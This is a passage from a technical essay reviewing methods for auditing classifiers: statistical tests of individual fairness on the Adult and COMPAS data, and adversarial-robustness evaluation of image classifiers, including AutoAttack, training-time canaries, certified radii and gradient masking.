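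That choice makes the linear program trivial, because every move either uses none of the budget or is forbidden. The budget therefore has no effect, and FaiTH is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or sex were different. This is an ordinary sample proportion. It has no kink and its limiting distribution is normal, so the special bootstrap wasn't needed. With about 1,700 people in the audit set, the textbook interval for a proportion of 0.06 runs from 0.05 to 0.07, which matches the average interval that Xue and colleagues report for their plain logistic regression.

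Xue and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0365, the midpoint of various estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent. Like 1.25, this number comes from another context. A rate of wrongful imprisonment doesn't establish how often a prediction may depend on someone's race, and they write that there is no generic recipe for choosing the tolerance.

The table gives averages over the 50 repetitions. The group gap is the absolute value of the average odds difference, which averages the differences between groups in the true-positive and false-positive rates.

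| Classifier | FaiTH | One-sided lower bound | Accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Learned fair representation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Regression selected with FaiTH | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The middle three methods aim to reduce differences between groups, and all of them do. Two of them also more than double the share of people whose correct classification depends on their race or sex. Xue and colleagues found a large coefficient on race in the reweighted regression, which means the model reduced the differences between groups by treating otherwise identical people differently. For the learned representation, the rise from 0.06 to 0.07 is well within the variation between repetitions.

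Whether the plain regression passes depends on the tolerance. The model gets about 33% of people wrong, and the worst change of race or sex adds 6 percentage points, so its error-rate ratio is about $0.39/0.33 \approx 1.18$. FaiTH rejects the model at 0.0365, but an auditor who applied the five-fourths standard to the same counterparts would pass it.

The optimal plan also shows who is affected, which an average loss ratio doesn't. In one audit of the plain regression, the model correctly predicted that 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45 would reoffend, but would have predicted that they wouldn't if they had been white women. It also correctly predicted that some young white men and women and some young Black women wouldn't reoffend, but would have predicted that they would if they had been Black men. Xue and colleagues found no unequal treatment of people aged 25 to 45 or people with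 one to three earlier offences.

Xue and colleagues used the test to choose the last classifier in the table. They fitted logistic regressions with different strengths of a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, discarded those whose lower bound on separate validation data exceeded 0.0365, and kept the most accurate of the rest. It was the only one of the five classifiers in the table that passed. In the run they describe in detail, the chosen model dropped sex but still used race, presumably with a coefficient too small to change many decisions.

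## What the fairness audits found

Maity and colleagues first ran the gradient flow test on simple models they built to be fair or unfair, and then on classifiers trained on real data.

### Simulated data

Maity and colleagues later rotated the metric in this same simulation. It has 400 people in two groups whose centres are 3 units apart on the irrelevant first feature, and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a group. They varied the weights over a grid in steps of 0.4, which gave 441 logistic models, and chose the best-fitting intercept for each.

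With the correct metric, the cutoff for the weight on the irrelevant feature is about 1.5, though the grid only places it between 1.2 and 1.6. This cutoff is generous, because a weight of 1.5 over a gap of 3 units multiplies the odds by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, so a model can pass while giving typical members of the two groups very different predictions. Maity and colleagues say that the severity of such a violation depends on the problem, and that an auditor with a trusted metric may want a stricter tolerance than 1.25. As the tolerance approaches 1, the test rejects every model with any weight on the irrelevant feature but still permits any weight on the other.

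The simulation's printed rule for the labels can't be right. It gives label 1 to everyone whose score is above zero, but the scores average 0.3 in both groups with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so practically everyone gets label 1 and no finite intercept fits best.

### Four classifiers on the Adult data

The main study uses the 45,222 people with complete records in the Adult dataset. In each of ten random splits, Maity and colleagues trained four classifiers on 80% of the records and audited them on the other 20%, about 9,000 people.

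- Baseline is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units.
- Project is a similar network that first removes the part of each record lying in the sensitive subspace.
- Reductions retrains a classifier on reweighted examples until it roughly satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls this one of the strongest group constraints.
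- SenSR, the method of Yurochkin and colleagues, trains a network on adversarial counterparts. For each batch of examples it searches for the counterparts with the worst penalised loss, adjusts the penalty weight so that their average squared distance moves towards a fixed budget, and updates the network to do better on them.

The table gives averages over the ten splits, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners, which matters because only a quarter of the people earn over $50,000. The gaps are average odds differences, this time with their signs.

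| | Baseline | Project | Reductions | SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Gender gap | −0.151 | −0.147 | 0.001 | −0.074 |
| Race gap | −0.061 | −0.053 | −0.027 | −0.048 |
| Loss-ratio bound $T_n$ | 3.676 ± 2.164 | 1.660 ± 0.355 | 5.712 ± 2.264 | 1.021 ± 0.008 |
| Splits rejected | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Error-ratio bound $\tilde T_n$ | 2.262 ± 0.356 | 1.800 ± 0.584 | 3.275 ± 0.343 | 1.081 ± 0.041 |
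| Splits rejected | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The error ratios can be converted into error rates on the counterparts. If Baseline's overall error rate is close to its balanced error rate of 18%, it gets at least 41% of the counterparts wrong. The same calculation gives about 65% for Reductions and 25% for SenSR. SenSR makes more errors than the others on the original inputs, which makes a low ratio easier to achieve. But this explains little of the difference, because SenSR's error rate rises by only about 2 percentage points on the counterparts, compared with 23 for Baseline.

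Baseline's loss-ratio bound varies widely across splits, with a standard deviation that is 59% of its average, compared with 16% for the error-ratio bound. This is probably because the model makes confident predictions for a few people, whose starting losses are therefore tiny. An auditor who used only one split could have reported almost any figure from just above 1.25 to 6 or more for the same kind of model.

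Maity and colleagues also plotted $T_n$ against the number of steps. SenSR stays below the tolerance at every stopping time, and an auditor who stopped early could have passed all four classifiers. Maity and colleagues take SenSR's flat curve as practical confirmation that the false-alarm rate is under control. This is a bit circular, because the evidence that SenSR is fair comes from the same test. SenSR's ratio is also so far below 1.25 that the test should almost never raise a false alarm on it. A better check would count how often the test rejects a model whose audit value is exactly 1.25.

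### How much SenSR's pass is worth

SenSR trains against nearly the same changes that the audit makes. Both use the penalised loss and learn the metric by the same method, but SenSR uses the training records and the audit uses the test records. Passing the audit therefore shows that the training worked and that its effect carries over to new people, but it is much weaker evidence of fairness under a different metric.

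Project's results suggest that even the difference between the two sets of records affects the audit. A Project network is built so that movement within the subspace learned from the training records doesn't change its output. If the audit had used that same subspace, the unpenalised movement would not have changed the loss, and a penalty weight of 50 allows little movement in other directions. Yet the test rejected Project in nine splits out of ten. Much of its loss ratio probably comes from the mismatch between two estimates of the same subspace, since a long flow has time to move far in the directions where they differ. If so, Project's failure partly reflects the instability of the learned metric. SenSR scored 1.021 despite the same mismatch, which is evidence in its favour.

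Yurochkin and colleagues had already checked SenSR on Adult without a gradient search. They made two copies of every record, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife, and counted how often the model classified the two differently. They did the same with four copies covering the combinations of sex and race. The gender gap in the table is the difference between men's and women's rates of correct classification, calculated within each of the two income classes and combined as a root mean square.

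| | Balanced accuracy | Changes between husband and wife | Changes with sex or race | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 0.179 |
| Project | 82.7% | 13.2% | 0% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.068 |

Of the last two columns of changes, the husband-and-wife comparison is more informative because it is more independent of the sensitive directions. Project's 0% in the other column is automatic, since its sensitive subspace includes the sex and race columns, and SenSR trains on the same directions. Yurochkin and colleagues stress that these directions don't directly use the husband and wife columns, and they present SenSR's result as a sign that its fairness generalises. But the regression that predicts sex can draw heavily on the husband and wife columns, so the learned direction probably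 contains much of the difference between them. Even so, SenSR still gives about one person in 15 a different answer depending on whether the record says "husband" or "wife".

SenSR's improvement comes with a drop in balanced accuracy of 4 points in this experiment and 5 in the later audit. Whether that is too much depends partly on how much of the drop came from features the metric wrongly treats as irrelevant. Neither experiment can separate that from the effect of removing bias.

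### COMPAS

Maity and colleagues repeated the study on the COMPAS data. The inputs are age band, sex, race, number of earlier offences, and whether the charge is a felony. They had left sex and race out of the inputs for Adult.

| | Baseline | Project | Reductions | SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Gender gap | 0.218 | 0.039 | −0.014 | 0.046 |
| Race gap | 0.260 | 0.227 | 0.037 | 0.237 |
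| Loss-ratio bound $T_n$ | 2.385 ± 0.262 | 1.161 ± 0.145 | 1.763 ± 0.069 | 1.098 ± 0.061 |
| Splits rejected | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

SenSR passes every time again, and Project now does nearly as well, perhaps because the two estimates of the sensitive subspace agree better with so few features. But SenSR's race gap is 0.237, only slightly smaller than Baseline's 0.260. An auditor who reported only the loss ratio would have cleared a model whose true-positive and false-positive rates differ between racial groups by an average of 24 percentage points.

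### Does group fairness make individual fairness worse?

Maity and colleagues conclude from the Adult results that "enforcing group fairness may incur individual bias". Reductions nearly eliminated the gender gap but scored 5.712, compared with Baseline's 3.676. Both scores vary so much between splits that this comparison is weaker than it looks. The difference is about 2.0, with a standard error of about 1.0 if we treat the splits as independent, which they aren't quite. The error ratios are much stronger evidence, since they differ by about 1.0 with a standard error of only 0.16.

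On COMPAS, by contrast, Reductions lowers $T_n$ from 2.385 to 1.763. Maity and colleagues call this improvement marginal, but it removes nearly half of the excess over 1 and is larger, relative to the spread between splits, than the deterioration on Adult. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because on COMPAS the model could use race and sex directly, and Maity and colleagues allowed Reductions to violate equalised odds by up to 0.16, compared with 0.03 on Adult.

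A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model scores people on $x_1$, which tracks sex and nothing else, and $x_2$, which is legitimate. Men average 2 units higher than women on $x_1$ and 1 unit higher on $x_2$. A model that uses only $x_2$ treats similar people alike but gives men a higher average score. To equalise the averages, the model has to compensate with a weight of −0.5 on $x_1$:

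$$\text{score} = x_2 - 0.5\,x_1.$$

Two people with the same $x_2$ now get different scores, which the audit will detect. If the original model's weight on $x_1$ was 0.2, group fairness has made the model more sensitive to sex. If the weight was 1, group fairness has made it less sensitive, but it may still fail the audit.

The COMPAS figures fit this account. Project and SenSR remove most of the gender gap by removing the model's dependence on the sensitive directions, so most of that gap came from treating similar people differently. They leave the race gap almost unchanged, so it probably comes through features such as earlier offences, which the metric counts as relevant. To close that gap as well, Reductions has to treat people who are close under the metric differently, and its $T_n$ is well above those of Project and SenSR. On COMPAS, then, group fairness does reduce individual fairness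 relative to an individually fair model. TheTComparison with Baseline hid this because Baseline's own individual fairness was so poor.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that the conflict isn't limited to separate cutoffs for each group. Any adjustment that makes unequal predictions independent of group has to take group membership into account, so for some original prediction $\hat y$ it gives members of different groups different results:

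$$T(\hat y, s_1) \ne T(\hat y, s_2).$$

Two people with identical features and the same original prediction can then get different outcomes, which violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant. This argument applies to adjustments that have access to group membership. Reductions on Adult doesn't have access to it when making predictions, so it has to rely on proxies for sex or race, like $x_1$ in the example.

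Most other experiments gave results similar to those on Adult. In the table from Yurochkin and colleagues, adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't recover the protected attribute from its output, halves the gender gap, but more people's classifications change when "husband" and "wife" are swapped than with Baseline. In the FaiTH study by Xue and colleagues, two group methods increased the dependence on race and sex in COMPAS, so the improvement with Reductions doesn't hold for every group method on that dataset. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that Zhou applied another group-parity method to Adult and found that individual fairness fell. It concludes that group and individual fairness are hardest to combine when the groups differ a lot, especially in their averages. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group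 Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) derives conditions under which the most accurate model with equal outcomes across groups also satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the principles do not conflict. On this view, the same egalitarian concerns can motivate both kinds of measure, and the clash comes from applying the measures without asking what causes the unfairness in a particular setting. The COMPAS race gap is an example. If policing patterns inflate some defendants' records of earlier offences, a metric that counts those offences at face value is wrong, and a corrected metric might reject the models that now pass. The mathematics still holds for any fixed metric, though, and an auditor has to choose one before running the test.

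### A benchmark with known bias

The real datasets don't record who suffered discrimination, so they can't establish whether the test picks out the right people. Castiglione and colleagues could check this on the synthetic data they built to evaluate fAux. They took pairs of real datasets and trained a generator for each. The label of one dataset became the outcome to predict, the label of the other served as the protected attribute, and the bias level set how strongly the two labels were correlated. They then combined the features either by concatenating them or by multiplying each feature of one dataset by each feature of the other.

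The researchers controlled the generators, so they could change only a person's protected attribute and measure how far the model's output moved. They marked a person as discriminated against if the output moved by more than a threshold. Each fairness test then ranked people by how suspicious the model's treatment of them looked. The table gives each test's average precision, which is 1 if all the marked people come first in the ranking. A random ranking would score roughly the share of people who were marked.

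| Source data | Features | Bias | Unfair map | Linear weighted slope | FlipTest | fAux | Normalised fAux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, backache | Blended | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Magic, backache | Joined | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magic, backache | Blended | 1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Magic, backache | Joined | 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
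| Australian, credit | Blended | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Australian, credit | Joined | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Australian, credit | Blended | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Australian, credit | Joined | 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FlipTest uses a generative network to turn each person into a similar member of the other group. The linear weighted slope uses the same type of metric as the unfair map but measures only how steeply the model's output changes at the original record, so comparing the two isolates the effect of following the unfair map's path. Following the path helps on all four datasets at a bias level of 1. At 0.5, it doesn't help much on any of them and is clearly worse on two.

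Normalised fAux beats the unfair map on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. Plain fAux does very well when the features are joined side by side but loses to the unfair map on three of the four blended datasets, so the ranking depends on whether the gradients are divided by their lengths. Castiglione and colleagues attribute fAux's advantage over weighted distances to its nonlinear auxiliary model. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind fAux, also argues in a blog post that a distance-based test reacts to models with large gradients whether or not they discriminate. The post demonstrates this only for a plain Euclidean distance, though the unfair map may well share the weakness.

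There are also reasons to think the benchmark undersells the gradient flow test:

- Castiglione and colleagues copied the penalty weight, step size and number of steps from the code that Maity and colleagues released, although these settings depend on the data's scale. They did tune FlipTest.
- They used a weighted norm for the metric instead of the projection in the Adult study, so the search couldn't move freely along combinations of features.
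- The benchmark ranks individuals by how far the output should move, whereas Maity and colleagues designed their test to judge a whole model by its average loss ratio.
- The definition of discrimination, a change in the protected attribute alone, is the one fAux approximates.

I would still not dismiss the result, since an average precision of 0.40 at the published settings is poor by any standard.

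The method was at least reproducible. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the unfair map's average precision didn't change in the first three decimal places, while FlipTest's had a spread of up to 0.285.

Castiglione and colleagues report running times only for FlipTest and fAux. On a Chicago policing dataset, training took about 1,086 seconds for FlipTest and 90 for fAux. The unfair map needs no auxiliary network beyond the regressions for its metric, but with the settings used for the Adult dataset it computes 500 gradients per person, compared with two for plain fAux.

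They also compared the tests on real data, including Adult, by checking whether each gave higher scores to ordinary models than to models trained to be fair. fAux separated the two best. But the "fair" models were trained with adversarial regularisation, and a related technique made individual treatment less consistent in the experiment by Yurochkin and colleagues, so a test that gives such models a bad score isn't necessarily wrong.

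### Audits since 2025

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the gradient flow test to a deployed system. The closest recent use is in the metric-learning study by Olson and colleagues, who report average loss ratios for classifiers they trained themselves. Most new work instead searches for discriminatory pairs. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the goal as finding as many unique cases as possible, and *FairLint-DL* (2026) builds such a search, with white-box access, into the code editor so that programmers see the cases early in development.

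A count of such cases has no error rate. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) criticizes the whole family of methods for this, but the statistical test it proposes looks for differences between groups. Maity and colleagues proposed searching for individual violations and then running a hypothesis test. The evidence for that combination therefore still comes mainly from their own two datasets and one benchmark by researchers who developed a competing method.

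## Auditing robustness to small perturbations

Under a plain norm, every change to the input adds distance, and the auditor tests whether a change too small to matter can still make the model fail. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the most common test allows each value to change by at most 8, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε (called $r$ in the earlier comparison between penalties and hard limits).

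### Four measures of robustness

Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the model already gets it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all $n$ test images that no change within the budget can break:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{d_i > \epsilon\}.$$

The attack success rate usually covers only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so it equals $1-\rho(\epsilon)/\rho(0)$. One defended model discussed below has an ordinary accuracy of 84.22% and a robust accuracy of 49.43%, which gives an attack success rate of 41.31%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also counts as successes the images that the model misclassified before the attack, which raises the same model's rate to 50.57%. An auditor should therefore always give the denominator.

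Nobody can compute $d_i$ exactly for a large network. The size of the smallest change an attack finds that alters the prediction is an upper limit on $d_i$. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A certified radius is a lower limit on how far an input must move before the prediction can change, and it comes from a proof instead of a search.

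Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the class that wins the most votes. If $p$ is a lower confidence limit on the winner's share, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a share of 0.96 gives a radius of 0.44, and a share of 0.60 gives only 0.06.

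All four measures concern decisions, so they are poor guides to the loss. They ignore any rise in loss that leaves the decision unchanged. With two classes, they also count a drop in the true label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 as a failure, although the loss rises by only 6%. The size of the smallest successful change is the most informative of the four, but to first order it equals the model's margin divided by the slope of that margin, so a small value can reflect either a steep slope or a small margin.

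Average loss can hide differences in robustness between models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* found that adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves during an attack but differed clearly in the step at which each image first failed. Most images failed at the first step on the ordinarily trained model, while many survived all 20 steps on the model trained with the larger of two budgets. An auditor interested in decisions as well as loss has to record both.

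### Standard evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two take projected gradient steps and adjust the step size automatically, a third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the last uses only the model's outputs. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because it combines different kinds of attack, checks for convergence and has no settings to tune.

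RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, since a defence can stop AutoAttack but few other attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 entries and found none newer than 2024. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

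| Images | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Making a network robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel reports an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category, compared with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

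A leaderboard with one budget also doesn't show how the ranking depends on that budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each value, all ten models moved at least two places. The researchers recommend reporting the whole curve $\rho(\epsilon)$, which an auditor can draw from a single run of attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Their combinations of such attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under the Euclidean norm. These combinations used 4,000 passes through the model per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. With a limit per value, the best result was 10 of 13.

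Audit results also depend on which implementation of an attack is used. In a benchmark published in April 2025, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the smallest successful change that any of them found. With a limit on the total change across the image, one of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version makes five random starts by default instead of one, and it used up its allowed passes through the model before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. An auditor who relied on it would have overestimated the models' robustness. The benchmark includes a leaderboard of attacks that Cinà and colleagues intend to keep updated.

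### Planting wrong labels before training

These tests all attack a finished model on a fixed set of images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that an average over such images can hide the ones that are easiest to break. They borrow an idea from privacy auditing, where researchers insert known records, or canaries, into the training data and later test what an attacker can learn about them. The robustness version works as follows:

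1. Train a reference model, with the defence under audit, on the original data.
2. For every training image that the reference model classifies correctly, find the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest logit. Use it to compute the score below.
3. Take the lowest-scoring 1% of images (500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10) and replace their true labels with the runner-up. The images themselves stay as they were, and no correctly labelled copy remains.
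4. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
5. Keep the canaries that the new model has learned, meaning those to which it gives the planted label. For each one, take 20 projected gradient steps that lower the loss on the true label, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and note the smallest budget that restores it.

If $z_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, $y$ the true class and $\tilde y$ the runner-up, the margin is $m(x) = z_y(x) - z_{\tilde y}(x)$, and the selection score is

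$$s(x) = m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

The second term is the same first-order sensitivity under a per-feature limit, but for the margin instead of the loss. It approximates the largest drop in the margin that a change within the budget can cause. The score therefore estimates the smallest margin reachable within the budget, and a negative score predicts that the runner-up can become the model's top prediction.

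Jung and Szyller are only roughly right to describe a low score as a sign that an image lies close to a decision boundary, because steep slopes also lower the score. Suppose one image has a margin of 3 and slopes that sum to 150, and another has a margin of 0.1 and slopes that sum to 20. At a budget of 8/255, their scores are −1.7 and −0.5, so the first is chosen ahead of the second, even though the first needs a change of about 5/255 to reach the boundary and the second needs only 1.3/255.

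The three defences tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, were Madry adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Madry adversarial training replaces training images with adversarial counterparts. TRADES penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy, and MART puts extra weight on images that the model gets wrong. The table's last column averages over the recovered canaries only.

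| | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | Mean recovery budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 3.9/255 |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 4.4/255 |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 5.3/255 |

The recovery rates are fairly stable. Over three training seeds they ranged from 88% to 91% for Madry and from 61% to 66% for TRADES. Changing the reference model replaced about three-quarters of the canaries but left the Madry rate between 89% and 90%. On ImageNet the three defended models learned only 2% to 15% of the planted labels, which left the audit much less to test. The budgets there also differed, since the ordinary attack stopped at 4/255 while the recovery search went up to 8/255.

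Jung and Szyller conclude from the gap between ordinary attack success and recovery that canaries expose failures which standard evaluation largely misses.

### Does easy recovery mean weak robustness?

The gap doesn't support that conclusion, because the two searches run in opposite directions. An ordinary attack takes an image that the model classifies correctly and raises the loss on its true label. Recovery takes an image that the model misclassifies and lowers that loss. The model learns what the true class looks like from the other 99% of the training data, so a mislabelled picture of a dog is probably close to the region that the model classifies as "dog". Recovery also has the harder target, because it has to reach one particular class, whereas an ordinary attack succeeds with any of nine.

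The same gap appears without canaries. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) studies small changes that turn wrong predictions into right ones. A dishonest supplier of test data could use such changes to hide a model's faults. The paper also uses CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy figures imply the rates for ordinary test images in this table.

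| | Mistakes returned to the true class | Correct predictions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, ordinary test images | 81% | 38% |
| Madry, canary audit | 91% | 37% |
| TRADES, ordinary test images | 75% | 34% |
| TRADES, canary audit | 64% | 39% |

Most of the Madry gap therefore comes from the difference between correcting a mistake and causing one. Under TRADES, the canaries are harder to correct than ordinary mistakes. Tao and colleagues also tried to push misclassified images towards specific wrong classes and succeeded much less often than with the true class, so the target class matters too, not only whether the image started out misclassified.

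In a control that supports the same conclusion, Jung and Szyller matched each Madry canary with a training image of the same class and a similar score, whose label they left unchanged. The trained model gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images, and the search restored the true label on 118 of them at a mean budget of 2.8/255. So relabelling didn't make images easier to recover. Jung and Szyller accept that recoverable images exist without any intervention, and say that the planted label only makes the failure more frequent, but in the canaries that failure is a wrong answer the auditor trained the model to give.

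A further experiment makes it hard to read a high recovery rate as a bad sign at all. Jung and Szyller varied how many copies of each canary went into Madry training:

| Copies of each canary | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 65.88% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 65.60% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.60% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 35.88% |

The more firmly the model memorises a wrong label, the harder it is to undo. If a low recovery rate meant a robust model, an engineer could make a model robust by repeating its labelling errors ten times. In fact the robust accuracy of these models fell slightly, from 51.44% with one copy to 49.46% with ten. (The one-copy row is also far below the 67.40% and 91.10% of the main Madry experiment, although the selection rule is the same. Jung and Szyller don't explain the difference.)

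Memorisation probably accounts for much of the contrast between defences too. Madry training learned 67% of its canaries and TRADES 98%. Multiplying these figures by the recovery rates shows that the search undid the planted label on nearly the same share of all inserted canaries, 61% under Madry and 63% under TRADES. Madry training may have learned only the easy labels, and only weakly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that Madry-style training has unstable gradients and fails to converge when 80% of the labels are noisy, though 1% noise is a much milder test.

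Jung and Szyller can raise the recovery rate by refining the canaries. They move each one towards the previous model's decision boundary, then retrain. Two rounds raised the recovery rate for TRADES from 64.29% to 73.81%. But an image that starts nearer the boundary needs a smaller perturbation to cross it, so the increase is weak evidence about the defence.

### Canaries and certificates

The audit compares certified radii for the certified defences. Under randomised smoothing, the mean radius was 0.061 on canaries and 0.449 on regular images. CROWN-IBP computes limits on a network's outputs over the whole range of allowed inputs. Its mean radius was 0.009 on canaries and 0.046 on regular images, measured as a limit on the change to each input value.

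Because a canary's label is planted, the certificate for a learned canary applies to the wrong answer. A radius of 0.061 means that the wrong class wins about 60% of the noisy votes. This uncertainty isn't a fault in the smoothed classifier, since the planted label contradicts nearly everything else it was trained on. An auditor would have to certify the matched controls to find out whether correctly labelled images of the same kind also have weak guarantees, which this comparison doesn't show.

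No recovery succeeded inside a certified radius. This suggests the code works correctly, but it was expected because the certificates are mathematically proven, apart from a 0.1% allowance per image for sampling error in the smoothed votes. The search covered only the learned canaries (234 for randomised smoothing and 164 for CROWN-IBP in the 1% runs), and its 20 gradient steps could have missed a violation.

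### What an auditor can use

The selection score is the more useful part of the method. In the Madry experiments, the model gave the runner-up label to 23.8% of the matched controls, which had low scores and correct labels. When Jung and Szyller picked images at random and trained the model on the runner-up label, it gave that label to only 13.4%. The score therefore finds images on which the model's prediction is easily changed, which an average over the test set would not identify.

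An auditor can use the score without planting anything, by ranking held-out images and running an ordinary attack on those with the lowest scores. The auditor could then compare the success rate directly with the rate for the whole test set. Jung and Szyller don't report the success rate for the lowest-scoring images. Their ordinary attack is a plain 20-step search instead of AutoAttack, so it may understate how vulnerable regular images are.

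This simpler version needs only the finished model and its gradients. The full canary audit needs control of the training data and at least one extra training run, which takes about 1 hour 20 minutes for Madry and 3 hours 45 minutes for TRADES on a single GPU. Scoring the images and running the recovery search together take about a minute. The extra run also produces a different model from the one in use. With 1% of the labels changed, the Madry model's ordinary accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16%, while its robust accuracy rose from 49.43% to 51.31%. The canaries therefore provide evidence about a training recipe, and a company that has already deployed a model would have to argue that this evidence applies to that model too.

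## Checking whether a result can be trusted

An average loss ratio of 1.02 may mean that the model is fair, or that the search barely changed the inputs. If the search changes no inputs, every person's ratio is exactly 1, and the formula for the interval gives a width of zero.

### When a weak search lets a model pass

A search can miss a real fault because it stops too early or settles on a local maximum. Gradient masking is another cause, and it is harder to notice. It occurs when harmful changes exist within the allowed range but the model's gradients don't lead to them.

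Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that were meant to protect image classifiers even from attackers with full access. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly. The gradients were unusable for one of three reasons:

- They were missing or wrong, because some step in the model wasn't differentiable or the arithmetic broke down.
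- They changed from one query to the next, because the defence added randomness.
- They shrank to nothing or blew up over a very long chain of calculations.

A lending model can have the same problem even if nobody has tried to defend it. If it sorts ages into ten-year bands before scoring, a small change in age usually doesn't change the output, so the search never moves age. A model built from decision trees has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the real model forwards but substitute a smooth approximation for such steps when they compute the gradient. An auditor could compute the gradient as if the model used the age itself instead of the band. For randomised models, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws.

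*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes masking in quantised models, which store numbers at low precision to save memory. Attackers get around masking by searching on a full-precision copy and testing the results on the quantised model, and an auditor can do the same.

Extreme confidence also masks gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in undefended networks that classify ballot bubbles as filled or empty. For one filled bubble, the network's scores for the two classes were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "empty" was then about $10^{-43}$, which the software rounded to zero, making the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero. The table gives one network's robust accuracy when the attack follows this loss and when it follows the difference between the two scores, which doesn't flatten out.

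| Budget per pixel | Cross-entropy | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

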